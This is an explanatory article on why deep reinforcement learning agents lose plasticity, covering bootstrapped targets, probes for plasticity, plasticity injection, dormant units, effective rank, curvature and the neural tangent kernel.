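# Why deep reinforcement learning agents lose plasticity: changing targets, early data, value overestimation and the optimiser

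## How a deep RL agent learns and what losing plasticity means

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and collecting rewards. Deep RL, in which the agent learns with neural networks, has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go and the video game Dota. Around 2021 researchers began to document that these networks often get worse at learning as training goes on. The agent's score stalls even though it keeps playing and updating its weights, yet a freshly initialised network of the same design can sometimes learn well from the same data.

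This failure is called plasticity loss. Plasticity is a network's ability to change its predictions when it trains on new data or new targets, and plasticity loss is the decline of that ability during training, relative to a fresh network or an earlier checkpoint. In *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) sort about fifty proposed remedies, but still put the mechanisms behind the loss first on their list of research topics. Proposed causes include constant changes in the agent's data and targets, overfitting to its earliest experience, value estimates that are too high or diverge, and optimiser statistics carried over from one phase of training to the next.

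### The training loop

A deep RL agent can learn to play Phoenix, a shooting game for the Atari 2600 console, from the screen and the score. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, describe the usual network for such a task. It has three convolutional layers and a fully connected hidden layer, with about 1.5 million parameters. It takes in the last four frames and estimates the value of each possible action, meaning the sum of rewards the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays well afterwards. A discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, shrinks later rewards. A network that predicts values is called a critic. This agent needs no other network to choose its moves, because it takes the action with the highest predicted value, apart from a small share of random moves for exploration.

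Nobody can hand the critic the true values, because nobody knows them. Temporal-difference learning gets round this by letting the critic's own estimates stand in for the future. Suppose that the agent was in state $s$, took action $a$, received reward $r$ and arrived in state $s'$. The critic, with weights $\theta$, then trains to minimise

$$\ell(\theta) = \Big( Q(s,a;\theta) - \big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) \,\big] \Big)^2 .$$

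The expression in square brackets is the bootstrapped target, which is one real reward plus an estimate of everything that comes after it. The optimiser treats the target as a constant, so an update moves only the prediction, towards the target. If the game ends at $s'$, the second term drops out. The weights $\theta^-$ belong to the target network, an older copy of the critic. In this agent, the target network stays frozen for a fixed number of steps and then copies the critic's current weights. Other agents use a slow-moving average of the critic's weights.

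In a hypothetical example with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 1, the target network values the best next action at 20, so the target is 20.8. The critic trains until it predicts 20.8. Copying then updates the target network, which now values the same next action at 23. The target rises to about 23.8, even though the screen, action and reward have not changed.

The agent stores its transitions in a replay buffer, which holds the most recent ones up to some limit, and trains on a random batch from the buffer at each update. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives two reasons for this. Consecutive frames are so alike that learning from them in order is inefficient, and mixing experience from many earlier versions of the policy smooths training and helps prevent oscillation or divergence. The replay ratio is the number of gradient updates per environment step. Lyle, Zheng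 and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, follow the standard Atari protocol of one update every four steps, a ratio of 0.25. Researchers who want to learn more from scarce data raise the ratio to 8 or higher.

This resembles supervised regression, but the 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cautions that the agent's current behaviour generates the dataset and the targets depend on the value function the agent is still learning. Change in the inputs or the targets is called non-stationarity. Lyle and colleagues point out that the targets would keep changing even if the policy and the inputs stayed fixed.

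The agent described so far is a deep Q-network (DQN). Double DQN, a common variant, chooses the next action with the current network and values it with the target network, which reduces overestimation. For simulated robots, whose joints take continuous commands, many researchers use SAC, from *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). It has a separate policy network and two critics, and it trains on the lower of the critics' two estimates. *SACn* (2025) counts five networks, because each critic has an averaged target copy. PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), keeps no replay buffer. It collects fresh data with the current policy and clips its objective so that moving the policy far from the one that collected the data doesn't improve the objective. SAC and PPO usually train with *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014), an optimiser that scales each step using running estimates of the gradient's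 mean and squared size.

Two remedies, layer normalisation and resets, appear in nearly every experiment on plasticity loss. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's activations to zero mean and unit variance, separately for each input. Lyle and colleagues added it after every hidden layer of a Double DQN agent and improved scores across the 57 standard Atari games with no further tuning, though they concede that this alone cannot prove that better plasticity was the reason. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) used resets, a cruder remedy, in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They periodically reinitialised the last layers of the agent's networks, or the whole networks in small agents such as SAC, and kept the replay buffer so that the new weights could relearn from it.

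### Defining plasticity and probing for it

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023) used a small experiment to separate plasticity loss from the effects of the agent's own behaviour. They trained an agent on the Atari game Up n Down for 200 million frames and saved its policy every 10 million. For each saved policy, they sampled states and computed how much reward actually followed, which gave them a series of regression problems with fixed labels. One network kept its weights as it worked through the series, while another started each problem from fresh random weights. The second network fitted every problem. The first took longer and longer to reduce its error, even though the problems were related and transfer learning would usually be expected to give it a head start.

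Lyle and colleagues define the quantity that declines here. Let $\theta_t$ be the weights at step $t$ of training, $\mathcal{L}$ a collection of new learning problems, each with its own loss function $\ell$, and $\mathcal{O}$ an optimiser with a fixed budget of steps. Plasticity is then

$$\mathcal{P}(\theta_t) = b - \mathbb{E}_{\ell \sim \mathcal{L}}\big[\ell(\theta_t^*)\big], \qquad \theta_t^* = \mathcal{O}(\theta_t, \ell).$$

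To compute $\mathcal{P}(\theta_t)$, we train the network on randomly drawn problems, starting from the current weights each time and stopping when the budget runs out. We then average the final losses and subtract the average from a baseline $b$. For regression, $b$ can be the variance of the targets, which is the loss of a network that always outputs their mean. A network that does no better than that scores 0, and one that fits the new targets perfectly scores $b$. The baseline cancels in the change over training, $\mathcal{P}(\theta_t) - \mathcal{P}(\theta_0)$, which equals the fresh network's average final loss minus the trained network's. The change is negative when plasticity has gone down.

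The survey by Klein and colleagues generalises this. It allows the data and the loss function to change from task to task, and counts a repair such as a reset as a separate step between tasks. It still compares the network with a fresh one, but reverses the sign, so a positive number means lost plasticity.

In Lyle and colleagues' tests, older networks learned new targets more slowly, but their learning curves did not level off at a higher loss. The fixed budget therefore matters, because a probe with an unlimited budget would presumably have shown a much smaller loss of plasticity.

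The definition still needs some actual learning problems. Lyle and colleagues wanted targets that favour no particular kind of task, and they chose

$$g(x) = a + \sin\!\big(10^5 f(x;\omega_0)\big),$$

where $f(\cdot\,;\omega_0)$ is a network of the same design with random weights. The huge multiplier does the work. Two game screens for which the random network's outputs differ by only 0.001 end up about sixteen full cycles apart inside the sine, so even similar screens get unrelated targets between $-1$ and $1$ (shifted by $a$). The network has little choice but to memorise them.

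Every 5,000 optimiser steps, Lyle and colleagues pause the agent, copy its weights, and train the copy on these targets for 2,000 steps. The copy's inputs are transitions from the agent's replay buffer, and it uses the same optimiser as the agent. They repeat this for ten random functions and log the remaining losses, then resume the agent's training from the saved weights. Training for 2,000 steps was short enough to be practical and long enough for a newly initialised network to solve the task.

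The offset $a$ makes the comparison with a fresh network fair. A critic's average prediction drifts away from zero as the agent improves and rewards spread through its estimates, whereas a fresh network predicts values close to zero. Targets centred on zero would favour the fresh network from the start, so Lyle and colleagues set $a$ to the mean prediction of the network under test.

That corrects the average and nothing else. A trained critic might predict 5 for a hopeless screen in Phoenix and 40 for a promising one, while the probe's targets all lie within 1 of the mean. Before it can fit them, the critic has to flatten the value function it has learned. Its initial loss is roughly the variance of its predictions plus one half, the average of a squared sine, and the variance tends to grow as the critic learns to tell states apart. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding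 the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, therefore offset the probe separately for each input. Their target is

$$y = f_\theta(x) + \sin(\epsilon),$$

with $\epsilon$ drawn at random between 0 and $2\pi$ for every $x$. Each target now sits within 1 of what the network already predicts for that input, and the initial loss stays near one half per output at any stage of training. They report plasticity as the fraction of this initial loss that the optimiser removes within the budget. The fraction can even fall below zero, when gradients from different batches work against each other, and Bordne and Biedenkapp clip such values to zero before averaging. They use the probe on SAC agents that train under noise.

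The two probes measure somewhat different things, so their scores are not interchangeable. The 2023 probe measures how hard it is for the network to undo its old value function and learn new targets, while the 2026 probe mainly measures the learning. The 2026 probe seems closer to an agent's ordinary updates, when targets mostly shift a little, and the 2023 probe closer to a sudden change in the game. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that plasticity loss is a smaller problem when tasks change gradually, so probes with abrupt, unrelated targets may overstate the trouble that slow drift causes an agent. Lyle and colleagues acknowledge that a different distribution of targets might have given different numbers.

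### Plasticity injection: a test on the whole agent

A probe tests one network on artificial targets. It doesn't show whether the agent would have scored higher with a more plastic network, and a score can stall for many other reasons. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues devised plasticity injection to answer that question for a given agent and game.

They split the network into an encoder, the first three layers, and a head, the last two. At a chosen moment they freeze the head's weights $\theta$, draw a new random set $\theta'$, and make two copies of it. One copy, $\theta'_1$, will train, and the other, $\theta'_2$, stays frozen. From then on the agent's predictions come from

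$$h_\theta(x) + h_{\theta'_1}(x) - h_{\theta'_2}(x),$$

where $x$ now stands for the encoder's output. At the moment of injection the two new terms are identical and cancel, so no prediction changes and the agent plays exactly as it did before. As $\theta'_1$ trains, it moves away from its frozen twin, and the difference between the two becomes a correction to the old head. The number of trainable weights stays the same, because the old head leaves training as the new one enters. A reset also leaves the number of trainable weights unchanged, but it abruptly changes the predictions: the score drops for a while, and the agent explores in new ways as it recovers, so a gain after a reset has several possible explanations.

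Nikishin, Oh and colleagues ran Double DQN for 200 million frames on 57 Atari games, with three random seeds, and applied plasticity injection at 25, 50 or 100 million frames. In Phoenix, the ordinary agent had stopped improving, and injection doubled its final score. Injecting earlier helped sooner, which suggests that the agent lost plasticity at around 25 million frames. In Space Invaders, the ordinary agent was still improving, but an injected agent improved faster towards the end of training. The timing of injection made no difference there, and plasticity loss seems to have begun to affect learning only around 100 million frames. In Robotank, the learning curve showed no sign of a problem, and injection did not improve performance.

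In Assault, the agent stalled at a score of about 2,800, and injection did not help. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues looked up a recording of a strong player and found that enemies come only from above until this score, then also from the left and right. The agent had learned that shooting sideways was useless. It plateaued because it failed to explore, and a fresh head could not provide the missing experience.

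Across the whole benchmark, injection gave a consistent improvement in 12 games, a minor one in 18, a negligible effect in 24 and a negative one in 3. The researchers sorted the games by eye from learning curves with few seeds, so the line between minor and negligible is uncertain. Still, the count suggests that plasticity loss clearly held back this agent in about a fifth of the games. The benefit of injection grew with the replay ratio and the learning rate and shrank as the network got larger. It came almost entirely from the new weights, because resetting the optimiser's statistics for the last two layers without new weights made little difference.

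The test could miss a fault in the first layers because the encoder keeps its old weights. Replacing the encoder too gave the lowest scores of any variant, since the new network then had to relearn its features. Injection also preserves whatever the old head predicts, including values that have already diverged. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues call restored plasticity their best interpretation of the gains, not a demonstrated mechanism.

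### Forgetting, poor exploration and small networks

Plasticity loss makes a network worse at learning new tasks, whereas catastrophic forgetting, the better-known problem, occurs when training on a second task ruins performance on the first. A network that has just been fully reset has all its plasticity but remembers nothing, while one that can no longer learn may still do very well on what it learned long ago. Work on continual learning, where a model is trained on a sequence of distinct tasks, has mostly dealt with forgetting. Klein and colleagues stress that an RL agent can lose plasticity even in a single unchanging game, because its own progress changes its data and targets.

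Poor exploration means that the data lacks what the agent needs, as in Assault. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues tested for this in a simulated robot task, a running quadruped. They trained SAC with nine updates per environment step, which made it perform badly, and then gave the failed agent's replay buffer to a newly initialised agent. The new agent learned quickly, which showed that the data was good enough and the problem was in the network that had been training on it.

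The two failures are not always separate. PPO agents with continuous actions usually add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to their chosen action, and $\sigma$ tends to shrink during training, so the agent explores less. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) proves under mild assumptions that as $\sigma$ goes to zero, the gradient grows at least in proportion to $1/\sigma$ and the sharpest curvature of the loss grows like $1/\sigma^2$. Both are standard warning signs of plasticity loss. In these agents, some of what looks like plasticity loss may therefore be a side effect of a policy that has stopped exploring.

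A network can also be too small for its task, meaning that it lacks the capacity to represent the right function with any setting of its weights. Plasticity is whether training can reach that function from the current weights. Lyle and colleagues give the example of a network with a billion parameters whose units have all saturated, so that it has the capacity but gradient descent cannot use it. In their experiments, wider networks lost less plasticity, but a convolutional network that filled a GPU's memory still lost some on small test problems built from image-classification datasets.

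### Trainability and generalisation

So far, learning has meant fitting the training data, an ability called trainability. A network can keep this ability in full and still do worse on inputs it has not seen.

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, separated the two using image classifiers. They first trained a network on a subset of the images, as little as 10% of them, with up to half of the labels replaced by random ones, then trained it on the full dataset with correct labels. They chose this order because an RL agent also starts with little data and poor targets, then gets more data and better targets. They kept the number of gradient updates in the first phase the same across subset sizes, and they reinitialised the optimiser between phases so that its leftover statistics could not explain the result. Pretrained and fresh networks both reached near-perfect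 accuracy on the training set, but the pretrained ones did worse on test images. This gap grew as the first dataset became smaller and noisier.

They then tried remedies on the hardest version, with 10% of the data and 50% random labels. Four methods designed to preserve trainability made the training loss fall faster, but none improved test accuracy. Data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and a penalty on large weights helped in part. The best single method, shrink and perturb, pulled every weight most of the way back to its initial value. These are supervised classifiers, so extending the result to RL is an analogy, but it suggests that a network can score well on a probe and still generalise poorly.

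The literature does not always separate the two meanings. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) counts both as plasticity loss. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) describes the relation between them as unsettled, but says that a network that can no longer fit new data will not generalise to it either, while one that can still fit new data may not generalise.

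Generalisation is harder to measure in RL because most RL problems have no separate test set. Lyle and colleagues chose their definition partly for that reason, and both sine probes measure only trainability. Generalisation still appears to matter for agents. Lee and colleagues tested their remedy on the Atari-100k benchmark, which allows an agent only 100,000 interactions per game. They periodically reset the current network to the weights of its slow-moving target network, and two strong agents learned more from the same amount of play. The higher scores do not show which of the two abilities improved, but generalisation seems more likely because they had developed the method on classifiers whose trainability was never in doubt.

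## What changes inside a network that has lost plasticity

Researchers who compared trained networks with fresh ones have found units that no longer respond, features that overlap more, larger weights, a loss that curves more sharply in some directions and is flat in more of the others, and gradients that are more alike across inputs. They have proposed each change as an explanation of plasticity loss, but the changes tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which ones slow learning and which merely accompany it.

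### Dead, dormant and linearised units

A unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and passes it through an activation function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the sum is negative for every input, the unit is dead and contributes nothing to the predictions. No gradient reaches its incoming weights, because the ReLU has zero slope for negative sums. Its outgoing weights do not change either, because their gradient is proportional to the unit's output. The unit recovers only if changes in earlier layers push its sum above zero again.

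Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to units that are nearly silent. Let $m_i$ be the average size of unit $i$'s output, ignoring its sign, over a set of inputs such as a batch from the replay buffer. In a layer of $n$ units, the score of unit $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{n\, m_i}{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n}.$$ The average score in a layer is 1, and a unit is $\tau$-dormant if its score is at most $\tau$. With $\tau = 0$ the definition covers only units that always output zero. With $\tau = 0.1$ it also covers units whose average output is a tenth of the layer's average or less.

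In DQN agents on Atari, the share of dormant units (those with a score of zero) rose steadily during training, and it rose faster at higher replay ratios. Units that had gone dormant mostly stayed dormant, and removing them left the agent's performance unchanged. Sokar and colleagues used ordinary regression to train the network of a DQN agent with many dormant units to imitate a better agent. This network got worse as the training went on, while a fresh network kept improving. The old network surely differed from the fresh one in other ways too, so this comparison cannot show that dormant units caused the decline.

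ReDo, a remedy for dormant units, is a better test of whether they impair learning. At regular intervals, it draws new incoming weights for each dormant unit and sets the outgoing weights to zero, which barely changes the predictions. DQN's average performance on 17 games collapsed without ReDo as the replay ratio rose from 0.25 to 2, but the agent benefited from the extra updates when ReDo was used.

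A unit can also fail while it is fully active. A ReLU whose sum is positive for every input passes that sum on unchanged, so it acts as a linear function. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) call these "zombie units" in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*. Gradients still flow through them, but a stack of linear functions is itself linear, so a network with many such units can represent fewer functions. The numbers of dead and linearised units both rise sharply just after an abrupt change of task. The dormancy score misses linearised units because their outputs can be the largest in the layer. It also misses other kinds of saturated unit. Klein and colleagues point out that a tanh unit that outputs nearly 1 for every input is far from dormant, yet almost no gradient passes through it.

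*Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how newer RL networks make activations harder to interpret. Residual networks merge several branches before the activation function, which hides what each branch contributed. A leaky ReLU keeps a small slope for negative inputs, so a unit with an output near zero can still learn. Normalisation rescales a whole layer, so a unit's output also depends on the other units in that layer.

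Liu and colleagues keep the form of the dormancy score but replace a unit's average output with the average size of the loss gradient at that unit. They prove that in a plain ReLU network, a unit with a dormancy score of zero also has a gradient score of zero. The two scores disagree in BRO-net, a residual network with layer normalisation, when it learns to make a simulated dog walk. There, ReDo reinitialised many units that were receiving large gradients and missed units that received almost none. Resetting the low-gradient units instead gave higher returns on four dog and humanoid tasks.

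A small gradient is also ambiguous, because a unit may have nothing to correct on the current data. Liu and colleagues followed 1,000 low-gradient units from early in training and found that none recovered, which partly answers this objection. But in a SAC agent with tanh units, the share of low-gradient units kept growing even though resetting them gave better scores than ReDo, so a growing share can accompany better performance.

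### Falling effective rank

The last hidden layer of a critic turns each state into a list of $d$ numbers, the state's features, and the output layer takes a weighted sum of them. If the features of many states form the rows of a matrix $\Phi$, the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_d$ of $\Phi$ measure how strongly the features extend along $d$ perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the number of directions that account for nearly all of the total:

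$$\operatorname{srank}_\delta(\Phi) = \min\Big\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \ge 1-\delta\Big\}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, a layer with four units and singular values of 97, 2, 0.5 and 0.5 has an effective rank of 2, because the first two values account for 99% of the total.

When the rank is low, states that deserve different values can have nearly identical features. The output layer then needs very large weights to separate them, and an update that raises the value of one state also raises the other's. Klein and colleagues report that the researchers who introduced the measure to RL found larger errors against bootstrapped targets in agents whose rank was falling. Those researchers suspected that bootstrapping makes the largest singular values outgrow the rest.

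*An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* (2022) examined the collapse of effective rank on three sets of tasks in offline RL, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset. It concludes that bootstrapping alone cannot explain the collapse, and that other factors can confound the link between rank and performance. Klein and colleagues name the learning rate and the activation function among these factors. They add that a collapse to a very small rank reliably identifies agents that have fitted their data badly. Effective rank thus seems useful for spotting a severe failure but much less so for comparing agents that are working.

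### Growing weights and a sharper loss

Lyle and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of network for 15 million steps on an image dataset whose labels they kept randomising. In every one, the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) grew as the network lost plasticity. They suggest that large weights can saturate parts of a network, and that when weights grow at different rates in different layers, an update changes some layers' contribution far more than others'. In networks with normalisation layers, large weights also shrink the effect of a step of fixed size, which lowers the effective learning rate.

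They also worry about curvature, because weight norm tended to rise along with the sharpness of the loss, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the curvature along its eigenvector. Suppose the loss along one of these directions is a parabola and the weight is a distance $d$ from the bottom. A gradient descent step with step size $\alpha$ changes the distance to $(1-\alpha\lambda)d$. If $\alpha\lambda$ exceeds 2, each step overshoots the bottom and ends farther from it than it started.

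The sharpest direction therefore limits the step size for all the others. With a sharpness of 200, the step size must stay below 0.01. The error in a direction with curvature 0.1 then shrinks by at most 0.1% per step, so more than 13% of it remains after 2,000 steps, the limit in the 2023 probe. With a sharpness of 20, the step size could be almost ten times larger, and 2,000 steps would remove practically all of the error.

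Sharpness might increase simply because any movement away from a carefully chosen initialisation makes a network worse. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues tested this by starting two copies of a network from the same weights. They trained one with plain gradient descent on a Q-learning loss with a periodically updated target network, and gave the other random Gaussian changes, each scaled to the size of the corresponding gradient step. To make the two comparable, they measured the Hessian for a neutral task, which was to move the network's current outputs by small random amounts.

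The largest eigenvalue grew in both copies, but the outlying eigenvalues grew much faster under gradient descent. Gradient descent also produced interference, in which reducing the loss on some inputs increases it on others, and the random walk did not. The direction of the updates therefore matters as well as their size. However, the copies were matched only on the size of each step. Random steps largely cancel, while gradient steps can add up, so the trained copy may have moved much farther from its starting point, and that distance could explain some of the difference.

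The learning curves from Lyle and colleagues' probe also suggest a problem with curvature. Older networks learned more slowly but did not level off at a higher loss, so they do not seem to have been stuck in poor minima. Their curves became more erratic, and sometimes the loss rose even on the batch used to compute the gradient, which is consistent with overshooting in a sharp direction.

### A degenerate empirical neural tangent kernel

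Curvature describes how the loss responds to a change in the weights. The empirical neural tangent kernel describes how an update on one input changes the prediction for another. For a network $f$ with weights $\theta$, its entries are

$$K(x,x') = \big\langle \nabla_\theta f(x),\, \nabla_\theta f(x') \big\rangle .$$

If the network takes a small gradient step of size $\alpha$ on half the squared error for a set of inputs $x'$ with targets $y'$, its prediction for $x$ changes by about

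$$-\alpha \sum_{x'} K(x,x')\,\big(f(x') - y'\big).$$

If all the entries of $K$ are equal, an update moves every prediction by the same amount, so the network cannot learn that one screen is better than another. If only the diagonal entries are nonzero, an update on one input leaves the predictions for all other inputs unchanged, so the network can memorise but not generalise.

In their 2024 paper, Lyle and colleagues computed the kernel on batches of 64 inputs for a fresh network and three that had lost plasticity. One of the three had trained on targets with a large average, while the other two, with ReLU and leaky ReLU units, had memorised a series of random labels. In all three, the off-diagonal entries had moved close to a low-rank matrix, so gradients for many different inputs had become nearly interchangeable. Lyle and colleagues argue that this is especially harmful when targets change,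 because a kernel with few usable directions may suit the current errors but not the next ones.

In 2023, Lyle and colleagues found a related pattern in Double DQN agents playing Atari games when they compared the directions of the loss gradients for different transitions. In the game Freeway, some random seeds learn to play very well and others never start learning. Every seed that improved had gradients pointing in different directions, while every seed that failed kept the nearly parallel gradients it had at the beginning of training. The failed seeds had therefore never become trainable. The researchers leave open whether nearly parallel gradients cause poor performance or result from it.

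### Testing the symptoms as causes

In the same 2023 paper, Lyle and colleagues applied the same test to four of the proposed causes of plasticity loss: weight norm, weight matrix rank, feature rank and activation sparsity. They assumed that a real cause should correlate with plasticity loss in the same direction under all experimental conditions.

One set of experiments used small RL environments built from image-classification datasets. Each environment has ten states and ten actions. In the basic version, the agent sees an image from the class that matches its current state, receives a reward of 1 if it picks the action with the same number as the state, and then moves to a random state. The second version assigns random labels to the images. The third rewards only the correct action in the last state, and the agent moves one state forward after a correct action and to a random state after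 a wrong one. In the first two versions, the agent's actions do not affect which images it sees, so the moving bootstrapped targets are the main source of non-stationarity.

Lyle and colleagues trained 128 DQN agents with different tasks, image datasets, optimisers and random seeds. During training, they recorded the four quantities and measured plasticity with the sine probe. Each quantity correlated positively with plasticity in at least one setting and negatively in another. Agents with larger weights had lost more plasticity when trained on images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, but slightly less when trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The correlation for weight rank also changed sign with the type of image, while those for feature rank and sparsity changed sign with the reward structure. Many settings showed no correlation, and even the clearest correlations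 were weak.

The 2024 paper gives a reason why weight growth could still be a cause. When all of a network's units saturate, gradients stop reaching its weights, and the weights stop growing. For example, one network might have a weight norm of 50 and learn well, while a second has grown to 100 and learns slowly. In a third, most units might have died when the norm was 40, and it hardly learns at all. Large weights look harmful when the first network is compared with the second, but helpful when it is compared with the third. Both results are possible even if weight growth damages all three networks.

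So a quantity can affect plasticity and still correlate with it in different directions. This can happen when plasticity affects the quantity in turn, when the effect is nonlinear, or when a third factor drives both. Successful learning is a plausible third factor, since an agent that learns its task may also move its weights further and build richer features. A test of this kind could rule out a cause only if it held the other causes fixed, and the 128 agents differed in many ways at once. The results do show that none of the four quantities alone explains plasticity loss everywhere, and that a researcher cannot infer a network's plasticity from its weight norm without knowing the task.

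Experiments that limit weight growth directly give better evidence, but their results are mixed. In the 2023 environments, a light penalty on large weights did not preserve plasticity, whereas layer normalisation did. In 2024, Lyle and colleagues found that combining the two worked best on a range of supervised tasks with changing labels. On Atari, however, the weight penalty interfered with learning, so it is unclear whether limiting weight growth would help there. Weight growth probably contributes to plasticity loss in supervised networks, but the evidence that it holds back RL agents is weaker.

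### Losing directions of curvature

Lyle and colleagues (2023) favoured the shape of the loss as an explanation, but curvature was not among the four quantities they tested across 128 agents. In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) looked for a measure that would explain the loss consistently. They trained small networks on 1,280 MNIST images and reshuffled the labels every 200 passes through the data. The networks differed only in their activation function, which was ReLU, leaky ReLU, tanh or none.

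The ReLU and leaky ReLU networks lost plasticity until they did worse than the linear network, which has no activation function and can compute only linear functions. The tanh and linear networks kept their low error. None of the established explanations fitted all four cases. The updates kept growing in the leaky ReLU network while it was losing plasticity, and feature rank fell in the tanh network, which lost none. When Lewandowski and colleagues added a penalty that kept the leaky ReLU network's feature rank high, the network still lost plasticity, so low feature rank cannot have been the only problem.

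One proposed measure is the effective rank of the Hessian at the start of each new task, which counts the directions in which the loss still has appreciable curvature. A network that is extremely sharp in a few directions and almost flat in all the others has high sharpness but low effective rank. Computing the full Hessian takes too much computation for most networks, so the researchers who proposed the measure estimated the rank from the gradients of individual examples. On a network small enough for an exact calculation, the estimate was accurate during the early tasks, when plasticity was declining, and somewhat less accurate later.

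On four image benchmarks, the Hessian's rank fell when networks with non-linear activations lost plasticity. Methods that preserved plasticity also preserved the rank, including a penalty that keeps the distribution of the weights close to the one at initialisation. Wider and deeper networks still lost plasticity, but later. The benchmarks are all supervised tasks, not reinforcement learning. Lewandowski and colleagues do not know why the rank falls.

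Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, explain why missing directions slow learning. They analyse a simplified ReLU network in which each unit's on or off state for each input is frozen, so that the output is linear in the trainable weights. Let $r$ be the vector of errors on the training inputs. Under gradient descent on the squared error with step size $\alpha$,

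$$r^{(k+1)} = (I - \alpha K)\, r^{(k)},$$

where $K$ is the neural tangent kernel on those inputs. The part of the error that lies along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks by a factor of $1-\alpha\lambda$ at every step. To reduce it to a fraction $\gamma$ within $T$ steps, the eigenvalue must satisfy

$$\lambda \;\ge\; \frac{1-\gamma^{1/T}}{\alpha} \;\approx\; \frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{\alpha T}.$$

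After 2,000 steps of size 0.01, an error component shrinks to a thousandth of its initial size only if its eigenvalue is at least about 0.35. If the eigenvalue is 0.01, 82% of the error remains. Prakash and colleagues use the term spectral collapse for a state in which too many eigenvalues have fallen below the threshold. The network can then learn a new task only if the initial errors are small or lie along the few directions whose eigenvalues are still above the threshold.

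The analysis also connects the kernel to curvature. If $J$ is the matrix of the network's output gradients, the kernel is $JJ^\top$, and for squared error a standard approximation to the Hessian is $J^\top J$. The two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so a degenerate kernel and a Hessian with few directions of curvature are largely the same condition. This helps explain why curvature tracks plasticity more consistently than weight norm or dormancy does. The number of large eigenvalues comes close to measuring the network's ability to learn in a fixed number of steps. It therefore describes lost plasticity well, but it doesn't explain what caused the loss.

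Prakash and colleagues attribute the loss of plasticity to training on earlier tasks. They prove that, in an infinitely wide version of their model, scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves the kernel unchanged, so new scrambled tasks do not damage the kernel by themselves. In ordinary networks trained on a long series of two-class image problems, the Hessian had many usable directions at task 50 and only a few isolated ones by task 300. Their remedy, which combines a penalty on large weights with a reward for high feature rank, preserved plasticity in all four test settings. The rank reward failed in all four without the weight penalty, which agrees with Lewandowski and colleagues' result on feature rank.

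The evidence linking curvature to plasticity loss is weaker in RL. Only one of Prakash and colleagues' settings is an RL task, a simulated ant on ground whose friction keeps changing. In their 2023 paper, Lyle and colleagues saw no obvious relation between the Hessian's eigenvalues and the scores of Atari agents, though they computed the eigenvalues for only one seed per game. Klein and colleagues describe an Atari-100k experiment with SAM, an optimiser that looks for flat regions of the loss. SAM reduced sharpness very effectively, but agents with periodic resets scored higher despite a much sharper loss, so sharpness can't be the only thing that limits these agents. The experiment is less informative about the number of curved directions, which resets may well restore.

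### Spreading features evenly

Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, return to the features and ask which arrangement of them copes best with moving targets. They consider a critic whose last layer computes $w^\top\phi$ from features $\phi$. Let $\Sigma$ be the matrix of average products $\phi\phi^\top$, which they assume stays constant, and $b_t$ the average of $\phi$ times the target at time $t$. The best weights at that moment are $w_t^* = \Sigma^{-1}b_t$. If $e = w - w_t^*$ is the gap between the current and the best weights, gradient descent in continuous time changes its squared length at the rate

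$$\frac{d}{dt}\|e\|^2 = -4\,e^\top \Sigma\, e \;-\; 2\,e^\top \Sigma^{-1}\dot b_t .$$

The first term always closes the gap, but slowly along directions in which the features vary little. The second term comes from the movement of the targets, which $\Sigma^{-1}$ amplifies along those same directions. Suppose $\Sigma$ has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.1 along two directions. Along the weaker one, the gap closes ten times more slowly, and the same movement of $b_t$ opens it ten times faster. If $b_t$ drifts at the same steady rate along both, the gap along the weaker direction settles at one hundred times the size of the other.

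For a fixed total, the weakest direction is strongest when all the eigenvalues are equal. Features with equal eigenvalues are called isotropic. Saheb Pasand and colleagues also argue for a Gaussian distribution, because rare extreme features can cause sudden jumps in the second term. The theorem covers only a linear last layer on features with constant statistics, and the drift term can still outweigh the corrective one. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer isotropic features, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent with them will keep up with its targets.

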